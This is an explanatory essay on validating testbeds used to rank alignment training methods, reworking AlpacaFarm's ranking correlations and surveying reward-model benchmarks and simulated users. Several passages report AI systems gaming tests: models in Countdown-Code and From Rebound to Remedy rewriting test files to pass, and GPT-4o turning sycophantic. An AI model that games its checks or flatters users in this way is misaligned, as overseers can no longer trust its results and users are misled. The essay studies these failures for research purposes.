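# Validating the simulators used to choose AI alignment training methods

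## What alignment testbeds are and what it means to validate one

An alignment testbed is a simplified, cheap setting in which researchers compare methods of training AI systems to behave as people intend. It stands in for the target process, which is the full training of a large model and its use by real people. Some testbeds replace human judges with software, others replace a large model with a small one, and a few contain no AI model at all, only equations or simple simulated agents. If method A beats method B in the testbed, researchers use A in the target process. Validating the testbed means finding out whether its result is a good enough reason to do so. Scientists who simulate societies, markets and ecosystems have argued about the same problem for some thirty years, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

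### Alignment training in brief

Developers first train a large language model on a huge body of text to predict what comes next, so the model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of an untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and calendar trivia. Alignment training then teaches the model to answer questions and follow instructions. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

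Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, so that it can hold a conversation at all. Then they collect preference data: a person sees a prompt with two of the model's answers and marks the better one. (Both may be wrong. The mark only means that one beats the other.) Next they train a reward model, usually another language model with its output changed to a single number, to predict these choices. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer 1 is

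P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. In the last step, policy training, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

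The reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If training optimizes the score too hard, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. In mathematics and programming, developers often reward the model for passing an automatic test instead, and the model may find a way to pass without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Developers make choices at every step of the pipeline, such as whose preferences to collect, how far the model may drift from its starting point, and how to deal with reward hacking. Here, a training method is one combination of these choices, and a method ranking is the order in which a testbed places several methods.

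### Why researchers use stand-ins

Lambert says human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or millions, and describes a smaller contract of about $500,000 with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers can expect to discard much of the early batches. The data also works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so comparing several methods fairly may require new human judgments for each.

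Developing a training recipe also takes a lot of computation. Lambert estimates that it can easily take 10 to 100 times as much as the last few runs. The team behind Tülu 3, an open family of models, ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on models of about 7 billion parameters before settling on a final model. Those experiments were already a stand-in for larger models, since the family goes up to 405 billion parameters. For the open model Olmo 3.1, developers continued a single reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 processors, or roughly 113,000 processor-hours. Few teams could repeat a run that large for each of a dozen candidate methods.

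Trying methods on the public can also go wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, with several changes to its training, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that each change had looked beneficial on its own, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Combined, the changes made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began a full rollback three days after the rollout finished.

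*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda, recommended exploration in simulated environments because it leaves less room for catastrophe. It also acknowledged that no simulator captures every complex situation perfectly and that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary.

### Three kinds of testbed

In a simulated-feedback testbed, such as AlpacaFarm (2023), a language model replaces the human annotators and picks the better of two answers. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same, and researchers no longer have to wait for weekly batches of human data. However, the model's biases may differ from those of human annotators, who, according to Lambert, tend to favor long answers, give too much weight to how an answer begins, and prefer answers that agree with them. If the biases do differ, a method that benefits from annotator bias will look better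 or worse in the testbed than it would with people. Many teams also use AI feedback to train the models they release, because human data is expensive. For those teams, the AI annotator is part of the target process, so there is no human feedback to simulate.

Small-model training environments use real training but scale down everything else. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds one around a number puzzle in which the model must combine the given numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. The model can alter both the file for its solution and the file containing the test, so it can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the test to pass everything. The researchers count an attempt as reward hacking if it passes the test but fails a separate, exact check that is not part of the training signal. They argue that the same loophole exists in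 commercial coding systems, where true success is expensive to measure and partly a matter of judgment. Of eight off-the-shelf models, only two learned to cheat when trained directly on the puzzle. But when the models first imitated about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, and then trained on the puzzle, one model with 7 billion parameters ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

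Researchers also use environments like this to compare remedies. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared several, using two small models trained on programming problems with write access to the tests. Without a remedy, the models cheated in 99.9% and 78.9% of cases and honestly solved under 2% of the problems. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that devise and test training methods, have also used small models in their searches.

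An abstract population model represents each AI system with a few numbers instead of a neural network. These might include how well the system scores on tests and how well it really behaves. The program then applies rules about how new systems differ from old ones and which of them developers keep. One such model treats alignment testing as a form of evolutionary selection. It takes very little compute to run for thousands of generations, and it can address questions that can't be studied in laboratory experiments, such as the long-run effects of many rounds of testing and replacement. But it is hard to tell which quantity in a real system each of its numbers represents.

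Many population models are agent-based models, which are programs in which many agents follow rules and interact. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from around 1970, which he first worked out with coins and graph paper. The model starts with coins of two colours placed at random on a grid, with some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if at least 30% of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise it moves to an empty square. After enough moves, the coins form solid blocks of colour, far more separated than the rule requires. The technique is attractive because interactions between agents can produce patterns that aren't written into the rules, but this also makes it difficult, because reading the rules does not tell you what the program will do.

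### Verification, calibration, validation, replication

Modellers distinguish four activities that people often confuse. Verification checks that a program matches its description. Calibration adjusts the program's free parameters until its output fits existing data. Validation checks that the program represents its target well enough for a stated use. In replication, someone else rebuilds the program from its description and compares the results.

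If a simulated annotator is supposed to see each pair of answers in random order, so that neither gains from coming first, its builders can verify this by reading the code and counting the orders. They can then calibrate the annotator by adding random errors to its choices until it agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Neither step shows whether a training method that wins with the simulated annotator would also win with human ones. Even if the code is correct and the agreement rate matches, the software may favour long answers more than people do, and then it will favour whichever method produces the longest. A second team could rebuild the simulation and get identical results, including the same bias.

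A program can also fail verification and pass validation. Buggy code that reliably predicts real results can still be used for prediction, although the bug may leave users unsure when the predictions will stop working. But if a model is meant to show what follows from a set of rules, the same bug makes it unusable, because its results follow from different rules.

Calibration is the check that people most often mistake for validation. The economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 1983 that econometric models that fit past data well mostly failed on data from outside that period. A modeller who holds back some data for a test, sees the model fail, and adjusts it until it passes has turned the test into more calibration. Publishing only the models that passed has the same effect. Likewise, if a testbed builder tunes a simulated annotator until it reproduces a known human ranking,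 the match shows little until the testbed also correctly orders methods not used in the tuning.

### Order matters more than scores

A testbed used to choose between methods has to rank them correctly, but it doesn't have to predict their scores accurately. Suppose three methods would score 60, 58 and 50 in the real process. If a testbed scores them 85, 75 and 70, it is wrong by as much as 25 points, but the best method still ranks first. If another testbed scores them 58, 60 and 50, it is never wrong by more than 2 points, but it ranks the second-best method first.

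Thorngate and Edmonds (2013), in *Measuring simulation-observation fit*, turned this idea into a statistic. Their opening example compares two invented simulations of a share price over 13 monthly readings. Simulation A draws a straight rising line that stays close to the prices. Simulation B strays further from them but goes up and down when they do. Thirteen readings make 78 pairs, and each simulation is checked on whether it ranks the two readings in a pair correctly. A gets 62 right (79%) and B gets 72 (92%), while guessing would get about half. Doubling the proportion and subtracting 1 gives a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking, on which A scores 0.58 and B 0.84. If the simulation covers every pair and there are no ties, this number equals Kendall's tau, a standard measure of rank agreement. The two simulations disagree on 19 pairs, and B is right on about 15 of them.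 Thorngate and Edmonds still do not declare B the better simulation, since A is the better choice for somebody who needs the price level.

The share of pairs a testbed orders correctly can be misleading when it is used to compare training methods. Five methods make ten pairs, and a testbed that swaps only the top two orders nine pairs correctly but still selects the wrong method. With three methods, a random order is entirely correct one time in six, so one agreement on three methods is weak evidence. Scores also vary when the same evaluation is rerun on the same model. Lambert reproduces figures from the Olmo 3 team showing a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The random seed of the training run can change the final model as well. If two methods finish half a point apart on GPQA, a single comparison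 is not enough to determine which is better.

A testbed also has to produce the misbehavior that the methods are meant to prevent, or it can't rank them. Six of the eight models in the Countdown-Code experiment never learned to cheat when trained directly, so a trial of anti-cheating methods on any of those six would have shown zero cheating for every method.

The ranking of training methods also depends on what one measures. *From Rebound to Remedy* reports the rate of honest success alongside the rate of cheating, because a remedy could stop the cheating by ruining the model's ability to write code. When OpenAI tried a new training recipe for GPT-4o with real users, it ranked above the old one by their reactions. The new recipe ranked below the old one on sycophancy, which OpenAI later concluded its trial had lacked the signals to show in enough detail.

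### What a simulation is for

Modellers of social systems distinguish at least seven purposes for a simulation. It may predict, explain observed data, describe a particular case, work out the consequences of a theory, illustrate an idea, act as an analogy, or help a group of people learn together. Each purpose requires different evidence, and meeting the standard for one does not count towards another. An illustration mainly has to be clear. A theoretical model needs correct code and a wide search through its settings, but no data. An explanation needs plausible mechanisms and a well-defined fit to observations. Prediction has a stricter standard. The model must repeatedly predict data that the modeller did not know at the time, accurately enough to be useful, and the modeller must give some account of the conditions under which the predictions hold.

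Schelling's model was a counterexample to the common assumption that the sharp segregation of Chicago must come from strong prejudice. It showed that weak preferences could be enough, which fully refutes that assumption. But the model contains no evidence about what actually caused segregation in Chicago, which may well have been strong prejudice, and it would be a poor basis for choosing a housing policy.

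People often take a model built for one purpose and use it for another. *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 Club of Rome study, illustrated how delayed feedback could lead to a collapse of the world's population. The study denied making exact predictions, but readers took it as a forecast. It also said that the model was ready to be of some use to decision-makers, which probably encouraged that reading. In the Cévennes in southern France, farmers who had played a role-playing game about pine trees invading their pastures asked to use the simulation behind the game to plan real land management. The modellers designed a new version with finer spatial detail instead of handing over the original.

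Choosing a training method means predicting that it will beat the alternatives in a training run that hasn't happened yet. Researchers may build a testbed for another purpose. Khalifa and colleagues made Countdown-Code mainly to explain how cheating gets into a model, and its tight control suits that purpose. They held the number of training examples at 2,000, varied only the share that cheated, and found that cheating started sooner at 10% and 20% than at 5%. They also tested remedies, including changes to the prompt and penalties in the reward. A company that used that comparison to choose a remedy for its commercial coding model would be using the testbed for prediction, so it would want at least one case in which a ranking from the small environment had held in a large one.

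A good explanation is often the best reason to expect a prediction to carry over. Knowing the mechanism can help modellers foresee when predictions will fail, which a record of past successes can't do. But modellers develop explanations by repeatedly checking the program against the data it should explain and revising, so a good fit is partly a result of those revisions, and a different mechanism might have fitted just as well.

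### Testing the training process in many simulated worlds

So far the question has been whether one testbed resembles one target. Kalai (2025), in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, a talk by a safety researcher at OpenAI, proposed using many testbeds. Kalai argues that a finished model is hard to evaluate, especially if it is more intelligent than its evaluators, so he would evaluate the alignment process, meaning the code that produces the model. Developers would write a large collection of simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and a small program that defines failure. The process would run from the start in every environment and train a new model there, and the simulation would play out the consequences. Failure could be anything the developers can program, such as unfair treatment, an AI that takes control, or a malicious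 user who destroys everyone with the AI's help. Developers could then test a principle such as "don't kill everyone" in simulation, without harming the real world.

The scheme offers a probabilistic guarantee. If the environments are random draws from some distribution, a process that does not fail in them will, with high probability, not fail in further draws from the same distribution. Kalai left the theorem's details out of the talk, but the arithmetic behind guarantees of this type is simple. If a process fails in a fraction ε of all environments, the chance that it passes n independent draws is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 environments, that chance is about 5%, so 300 training runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If developers try 20 processes and keep one that passes, they need more environments, because each process has its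 own chance of passing by luck. Holding the overall risk at 5% then takes about 600 environments for each process. Ranking processes takes even more. To tell a process that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, developers need more than 2,000 environments, and therefore more than 2,000 complete training runs, for each process.

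Kalai concedes that the idea is expensive and says that making it practical will take work on efficiency. He also concedes that simulators may be so strict that they reject sound processes, or so simple that they let dangerous ones through. Even if these problems were solved, people would still have to agree to adopt the idea.

The deepest difficulty Kalai raises is how to choose the distribution of simulated environments. Developers care about one environment, the real world, so they have to work backwards to a distribution from which the real world would be a plausible draw. No number of simulated runs can test whether they have succeeded. If the simulated users in every environment notice and dislike flattery, 300 runs without a failure don't show how the model would behave with a public that enjoys it. Kalai answers that relying on a single careful simulation of the real world would be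 worse, because it gives no guarantee if it is wrong, while a broad spread of simulations may catch the problem. Similarly, one would rather try a treatment on many people, or even on animals, before taking it oneself. This is a good argument for variety, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because environments from the same designers can all leave out the same thing.

Existing testbeds differ greatly from this scheme. Countdown-Code, for example, is a single environment that its builders chose by hand, so no theorem about random draws supports its rankings. Evidence for those rankings has to come from comparing them with the results of real training.

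## Comparing simulated feedback with human feedback

The most direct way to validate a simulated-feedback testbed is to run the same training methods twice, once with simulated annotators and once with people, and compare the resulting rankings of the methods. The second run needs the human data that the testbed is meant to avoid, so these comparisons tend to be small. The best-known one is in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), whose main result was a correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings. Its language models are long out of date, but it reports enough numbers for anyone to rework that result.

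### How AlpacaFarm simulates annotators

Dubois and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate 10,000 worked examples. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and both people and software marked the better answer in each pair.

The researchers collected human feedback from 16 crowd-workers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers' own judgments more than 70% of the time on a qualification test. They later removed one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Guessing would produce about the same rate, so the worker may well have been careless. But GPT-4 also drives part of the simulator, so this filter makes the human data look slightly more like the simulated data than it should.

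The simulator consists of 13 annotators, each a prompt to an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use the older Davinci003. The prompts differ in format, in the number of worked examples they contain and in how many pairs the model judges at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts include an instruction to prefer long or short answers. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because the models tend to pick whichever comes first. For training data, it also labels half of the pairs by coin toss, so the language models only have to judge the other half. Half of the coin tosses match the choice the model would have made, so this flips 25% of all choices.

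An experiment takes hours and costs about $70 in the simulator, compared with several days and $3,150 with people. Most of the human cost is a one-time payment of about $3,000 for the 10,000 training comparisons. Evaluating each additional model then costs $242.

The researchers compared the simulated annotators with the majority vote of three people. The simulated pool, before any flips, matched the majority 65% of the time, and a fourth person matched it 66%. The two groups also shared some biases. People chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs and the simulated annotators in 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%.

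### Why agreement with people was not enough

A single GPT-4 prompt also agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, and the best single prompt reached 68%. The pool of 13 annotators and the deliberately flipped labels are meant to reproduce the inconsistency of human choices rather than to improve agreement. An individual human choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time. The figure was 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt, 26% for the pool, and 43% for the pool with flipped labels.

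This inconsistency affects training because a reward model that learns from 10,000 noisy comparisons picks up some of the noise. A method that strongly optimizes for reward then finds answers that score well because of those errors. In the runs with human feedback, the win rate rose with the reward up to a point and then fell, a pattern called overoptimization. The 13 annotators with flipped labels reproduced this pattern, but the win rate kept rising with the single GPT-4 prompt.

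That difference was large enough to alter the ranking. Two of the leading methods were PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that shifts the model towards high-reward answers, and best-of-1024, which leaves the model unchanged, draws 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-1024 scored much higher than PPO when the single GPT-4 prompt judged the answers, but PPO scored higher when people did. A developer relying on that prompt would have chosen the wrong method, even though its judgments matched people's as often as the pool's did.

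The overoptimization came mainly from the flipped labels. It disappeared when the researchers removed the flips and kept all 13 annotators, and it appeared when they added flips to the single GPT-4 prompt. They tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimization. Because they calibrated the flip rate this way, the overoptimization can't also count as evidence that the simulator is right. Random flips are also a crude model of human error, since a tired annotator who always picks the longer answer makes mistakes in one direction. Modellers who require a simulator to match several patterns at once would also want it to reproduce a pattern that nobody had tuned it to match.

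### Reworking the correlation of 0.98

The researchers scored each system by its win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which judges preferred its answer to Davinci003's. In the human column below, people judged the answers and also supplied the training feedback for any method that used it.

Besides PPO and best-of-1024, the methods include expert iteration, which trains the model to imitate its own best-of-n answers, and binary FeedME, which trains it on the preferred answer in each pair without a reward model. SFT 10k is the starting model, trained only to imitate worked examples, and SFT 52k was trained on a larger set of them. The researchers did not train the other four systems.

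| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% | 5 | 5 |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% | 8 | 8 |
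| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% | 10 | 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings through the difference d between each system's two ranks. If there are n systems and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. The simulated and human rankings differ by two swaps, ChatGPT with PPO and SFT 10k with SFT 52k. Each of these four systems moves one place, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4. With ten systems, ρ = 1 − 24/990 = 0.976, which rounds to the reported 0.98. (The paper refers to eleven systems, which would give 0.982.) The simulator orders 43 of the 45 pairs correctly, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.91.

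### How a wide spread of methods inflates a correlation

The 0.98 correlation is calculated correctly, but much of it comes from easy comparisons. With human judges, GPT-4 wins 70% of the time and the raw LLaMA 7B wins 6.5%, so any annotator that can tell fluent, helpful answers from rambling will rank them correctly.

Suppose that a simulator reports each method's true win rate plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The human win rates of the ten systems have a standard deviation of about 17 points, so the expected correlation between simulated and true scores is 0.98. For the six systems that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the standard deviation is about 6 points, and the correlation would be 0.89. For variants of one recipe whose win rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the correlation would be 0.55. The simulator is equally accurate in all three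 cases, and the correlation falls only because the win rates are closer together. Given two methods that are truly 2 points apart, the simulator would pick the better one 68% of the time.

Rank correlations have the same weakness. If a simulator ranks ten methods correctly except for three neighbors, which it puts in reverse order, its Spearman correlation is still 0.95. But if only those three methods are under consideration, the relevant correlation is the one among them, which is −1.

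Dubois and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.94 when the four existing models are excluded. That figure still includes SFT 10k and SFT 52k, which use no preference feedback, so their results test the simulated judges but not training on simulated feedback. Only PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME were trained once with simulated feedback and once with human feedback. These four ranked in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is decent evidence that the simulator captures some real differences between methods, but much weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.98 suggests.

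The simulator had mixed success in ranking methods that performed similarly. PPO beat best-of-1024 with both simulated and human feedback, so a developer relying on the simulator would have chosen the right method. But PPO's simulated lead was only 1.8 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so another set of instructions could easily have reversed the order. SFT 10k and SFT 52k did rank in opposite orders under simulated and human feedback. Binary FeedME matched its starting model in the simulator but scored 6.4 points lower with human feedback, so the developer would have seen that it didn't help but not that it made the model worse.

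ChatGPT led PPO by 14.6 points with simulated judges but trailed it by 2.2 points with human judges. Length may explain part of this reversal, since Dubois and colleagues point out that they told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters and that human judges like long answers. It can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated judges like long answers too. Simulated judges may also have favored text from the model they run on, a bias that Dubois and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Every simulated judge ran on GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003. The reference was Davinci003, so this bias would also help explain why SFT 10k, the same model in both columns, scored 7.6 points lower with simulated judges. The bias may not change the ranking of the training methods that the team ran itself, because it lowers all their scores together. But it does mislead anyone who wants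 to know whether PPO beats the reference, which it did with human judges but not with simulated ones.

### What the comparison left out

The researchers dropped two other methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, before the human evaluation because they had done badly in development. This was a sensible way to save money, but it means the study could only have found methods that win in simulation and fail with people, not the reverse. A later version of the paper adds direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO tied with PPO for the lead in the simulator at 46.8%, but the paper reports no human result for it.

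The settings within a method didn't carry over either. PPO has a penalty that limits how far the model may drift from its starting point, and the researchers settled on 0.02 for human feedback and 0.002 for simulated feedback. The simulator could well rank two methods in the wrong order if they differ only in their drift penalty.

A developer also has to train again on human data after choosing a method, because the noise that makes the simulator better for comparing methods makes it worse for producing a model to release. When people judged the outputs, the model trained with PPO on the noisy simulated feedback won 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% for the model before PPO. PPO reached 50% with feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human feedback.

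### Scoring reward models without training anything

AlpacaFarm still requires training a model for each method. Testing only the reward model would take less compute, but it assumes that a better reward model trains a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption in a project called Preference Proxy Evaluations.

The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then scored all the answers with nine popular reward models. They paired each reward model's highest-scoring answer to a prompt with another answer, chosen by a random draw of ranks, to make a training example for DPO. This produced nine versions of Llama that differed only in the reward model used to train them. The researchers put these versions and three models without this training on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors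 compare answers from two anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

The nine versions scored between 1172 and 1216. On the Arena's scale, the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 1178 without this training, so training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement.

Frick and colleagues then looked for measures that are easy to compute and could have predicted these scores. They had 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 other language models. Pairwise accuracy, the share of those choices that a reward model reproduces, had the strongest correlation with the final scores, 0.77. The Spearman correlation between the reward model's ranking of the 20 language models and the human ranking barely predicted the final scores. Scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark at the time, correlated negatively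 with the final scores.

Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. But it also had the lowest pairwise accuracy, 56.6%, and the language model it trained finished near the bottom. When a reward model ranks whole systems, each system's position is an average over hundreds of comparisons, so unsystematic errors cancel out. Training uses the comparisons one at a time, including the errors. *Preference Proxy Evaluations* suggests using accuracy to evaluate reward models that will be used for training, and Spearman correlation for judges that will rank finished models. A testbed like AlpacaFarm needs its annotators for both training and ranking, so they have to do well on both measures.

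The researchers tested only nine reward models. If one treats these as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95. The researchers also computed 49 correlations, one for each of seven measures in each of seven categories of prompt, and the highest of so many will usually be too high. Recalculating the correlation from the published scores for all prompts together gives 0.71. The negative result for RewardBench may partly reflect the choice of reward models that already scored well on it, since a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation, just as the wide range in AlpacaFarm strengthened one. The researchers also tested only one language model with one training algorithm, and say that others may behave differently.

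*RewardBench 2* (2025), a successor benchmark, supports that last warning. Its developers compared its scores with results from two uses of a reward model. When reward models picked the best of 16 answers on seven sets of test questions, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results across 113 models. In PPO training with 17 reward models, the benchmark could identify the poor ones, but reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good language models. Some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. The developers advise copying the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

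*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also questions accuracy as a measure, citing several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not train better language models. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, while training also depends on how far apart the scores are. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers reward models for individual users' preferences, the Spearman correlations between three benchmarks and results when the reward models were used ranged from 0.03 to 0.37. The reported values are all consistent with a comparison of just six reward models. If the sample was that small, the differences between the benchmarks may be due to chance.

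### Measuring how much a ranking error costs

Spearman's formula treats all swaps of neighboring methods alike, although swapping two that are half a point apart hardly matters and swapping two that are 20 points apart could ruin a project. Robotics researchers often test control programs (called policies) in simulation before trying them on a real robot, and they have a measure that accounts for the size of the gap.

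*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) introduced a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. Each policy's violation is the largest real-world performance gap between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. The measure averages these violations over all policies, so lower is better. For AlpacaFarm's ten systems, ChatGPT and PPO each contribute a violation of 2.2 points of human win rate, the two SFT models contribute 3.6 each, and the other six contribute zero. The average is 1.2 points. The swapped systems therefore differed little in human win rate, which supports the view of Dubois and colleagues that the swaps were not major mistakes. Adding systems that are easy to rank can dilute this measure too, since each adds a zero to the average.

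Recent robotics papers usually report rank violation alongside the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson is unstable when the policies perform about equally well in reality. *DREAM* (2026) gives an example of a simulator that ranked policies correctly despite inaccurate scores. On two tasks, simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points too low in all but one case, yet the rank violation was zero and the correlations were 0.98 and 0.99. The paper compared only three policies, however, so the matching order is weak evidence.

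*H2RBench* (2026) compares four methods on each task. It describes rank statistics on four methods as unstable, so it pools 16 combinations of method and task into one correlation. This provides more data, but a wide spread in scores can again inflate the correlation. If some tasks are easy and others hard, both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator orders the methods at random within every task. *H2RBench* guards against this by also reporting the rank violation for each task.

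### The cost of choosing by simulated score

A developer with many candidate methods cares most about how good the chosen one will turn out to be. Suppose that each candidate has a simulated score S and a real gain G, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. Then

G = r·S + √(1 − r²)·E

where E is everything about the real gain that the simulator misses. E is independent of S and averages zero, so choosing the candidate with the highest S does nothing to E. The expected real gain of the winner is therefore r times the expected highest simulated score. For n candidates, that highest score is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which for n = 150 is about 2.65.

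With a perfect simulator, the best of 150 candidates would be 2.65 standard deviations better than average. If r is 0.87, the correlation that *RewardBench 2* found for picking answers, the expected gain is 2.31 standard deviations. If r is 0.37, the highest figure in *Personalized RewardBench*, the expected gain is 0.98. (The 0.37 is a Spearman correlation, which is close enough to r for a rough calculation.) When real gains have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the three gains are 7.9, 6.9 and 2.9 points. The winner's simulated score is 2.65 standard deviations above average in every case, so a weaker simulator overstates the real gain by more.

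A developer who screens 150 candidates at r = 0.87 does about as well as one who tests nearly 60 of them directly with a perfect test. At r = 0.37, screening all 150 does slightly worse than directly testing four.

A developer can still use a weak simulator to draw up a shortlist for people to test. Human tests of the top five of the 150 candidates add more when the simulator is weaker. They raise the expected gain of the best one from 0.98 to about 1.9 at r = 0.37, but only from 2.31 to about 2.5 at r = 0.87. At AlpacaFarm's prices, and excluding computing, screening 150 candidates that share one set of simulated labels costs about $1,500, and human feedback and evaluation for the five finalists cost about $4,200.

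The calculation depends on assumptions that real testbeds often break, and breaking them mostly makes the simulator look too good. It assumes that the candidates are independent draws, but 150 variants of one recipe have much in common. It assumes that the human test is exact, but an evaluation on 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly 2 points. It also assumes that r was measured on candidates as similar to each other as the ones being compared, but published correlations often come from candidates that differ much more.

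The most doubtful assumption is that r stays the same at the top of the range. Some candidates score highly because of the simulator's mistakes, and a search through 150 candidates will tend to find them. Among the top few, simulated score may then be unrelated to real gain, or negatively related to it, as in AlpacaFarm's overoptimization curves, where win rates fell at the highest rewards.

### Whether simulated people still resemble real ones

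Today's simulators use far stronger language models than the simulators of 2023 did, but studies from 2025 and 2026 don't show that the problem has gone away. Many of these studies are about simulated users, which hold a whole conversation with an AI system instead of choosing between two answers.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports the most favorable result, using 909 conversations in which people worked with AI systems on mathematics tutoring and document writing. The best simulated users worked from a profile of a real user's background and writing style. Their ratings of the assistants had a Spearman correlation of 0.7 with human ratings on both tasks.

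Two studies used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service requests from a simulated customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 real people on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, were rarely frustrated or vague, and gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with them. An error like this doesn't affect the ranking of agents if it helps them all equally, but it would hide the advantage of an agent that copes well with confused customers.

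In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, so no single adjustment would fix the scores. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A training method that scores best with simulated users may therefore not be the best for these groups.

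In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants with different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, the most common approach. Another was the same model after further training on messages that real people wrote to chatbots. The researchers then asked 283 people to work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn.

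Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score in conversations with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 50.6% of the time (±4 points), which is no detectable improvement. People preferred the assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages to the untrained assistant 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3% of the time. Using a larger language model did not make the role-playing simulator significantly more useful, but it did help the simulator based on real messages. This suggests that role-playing simulators won't improve simply because language models do.

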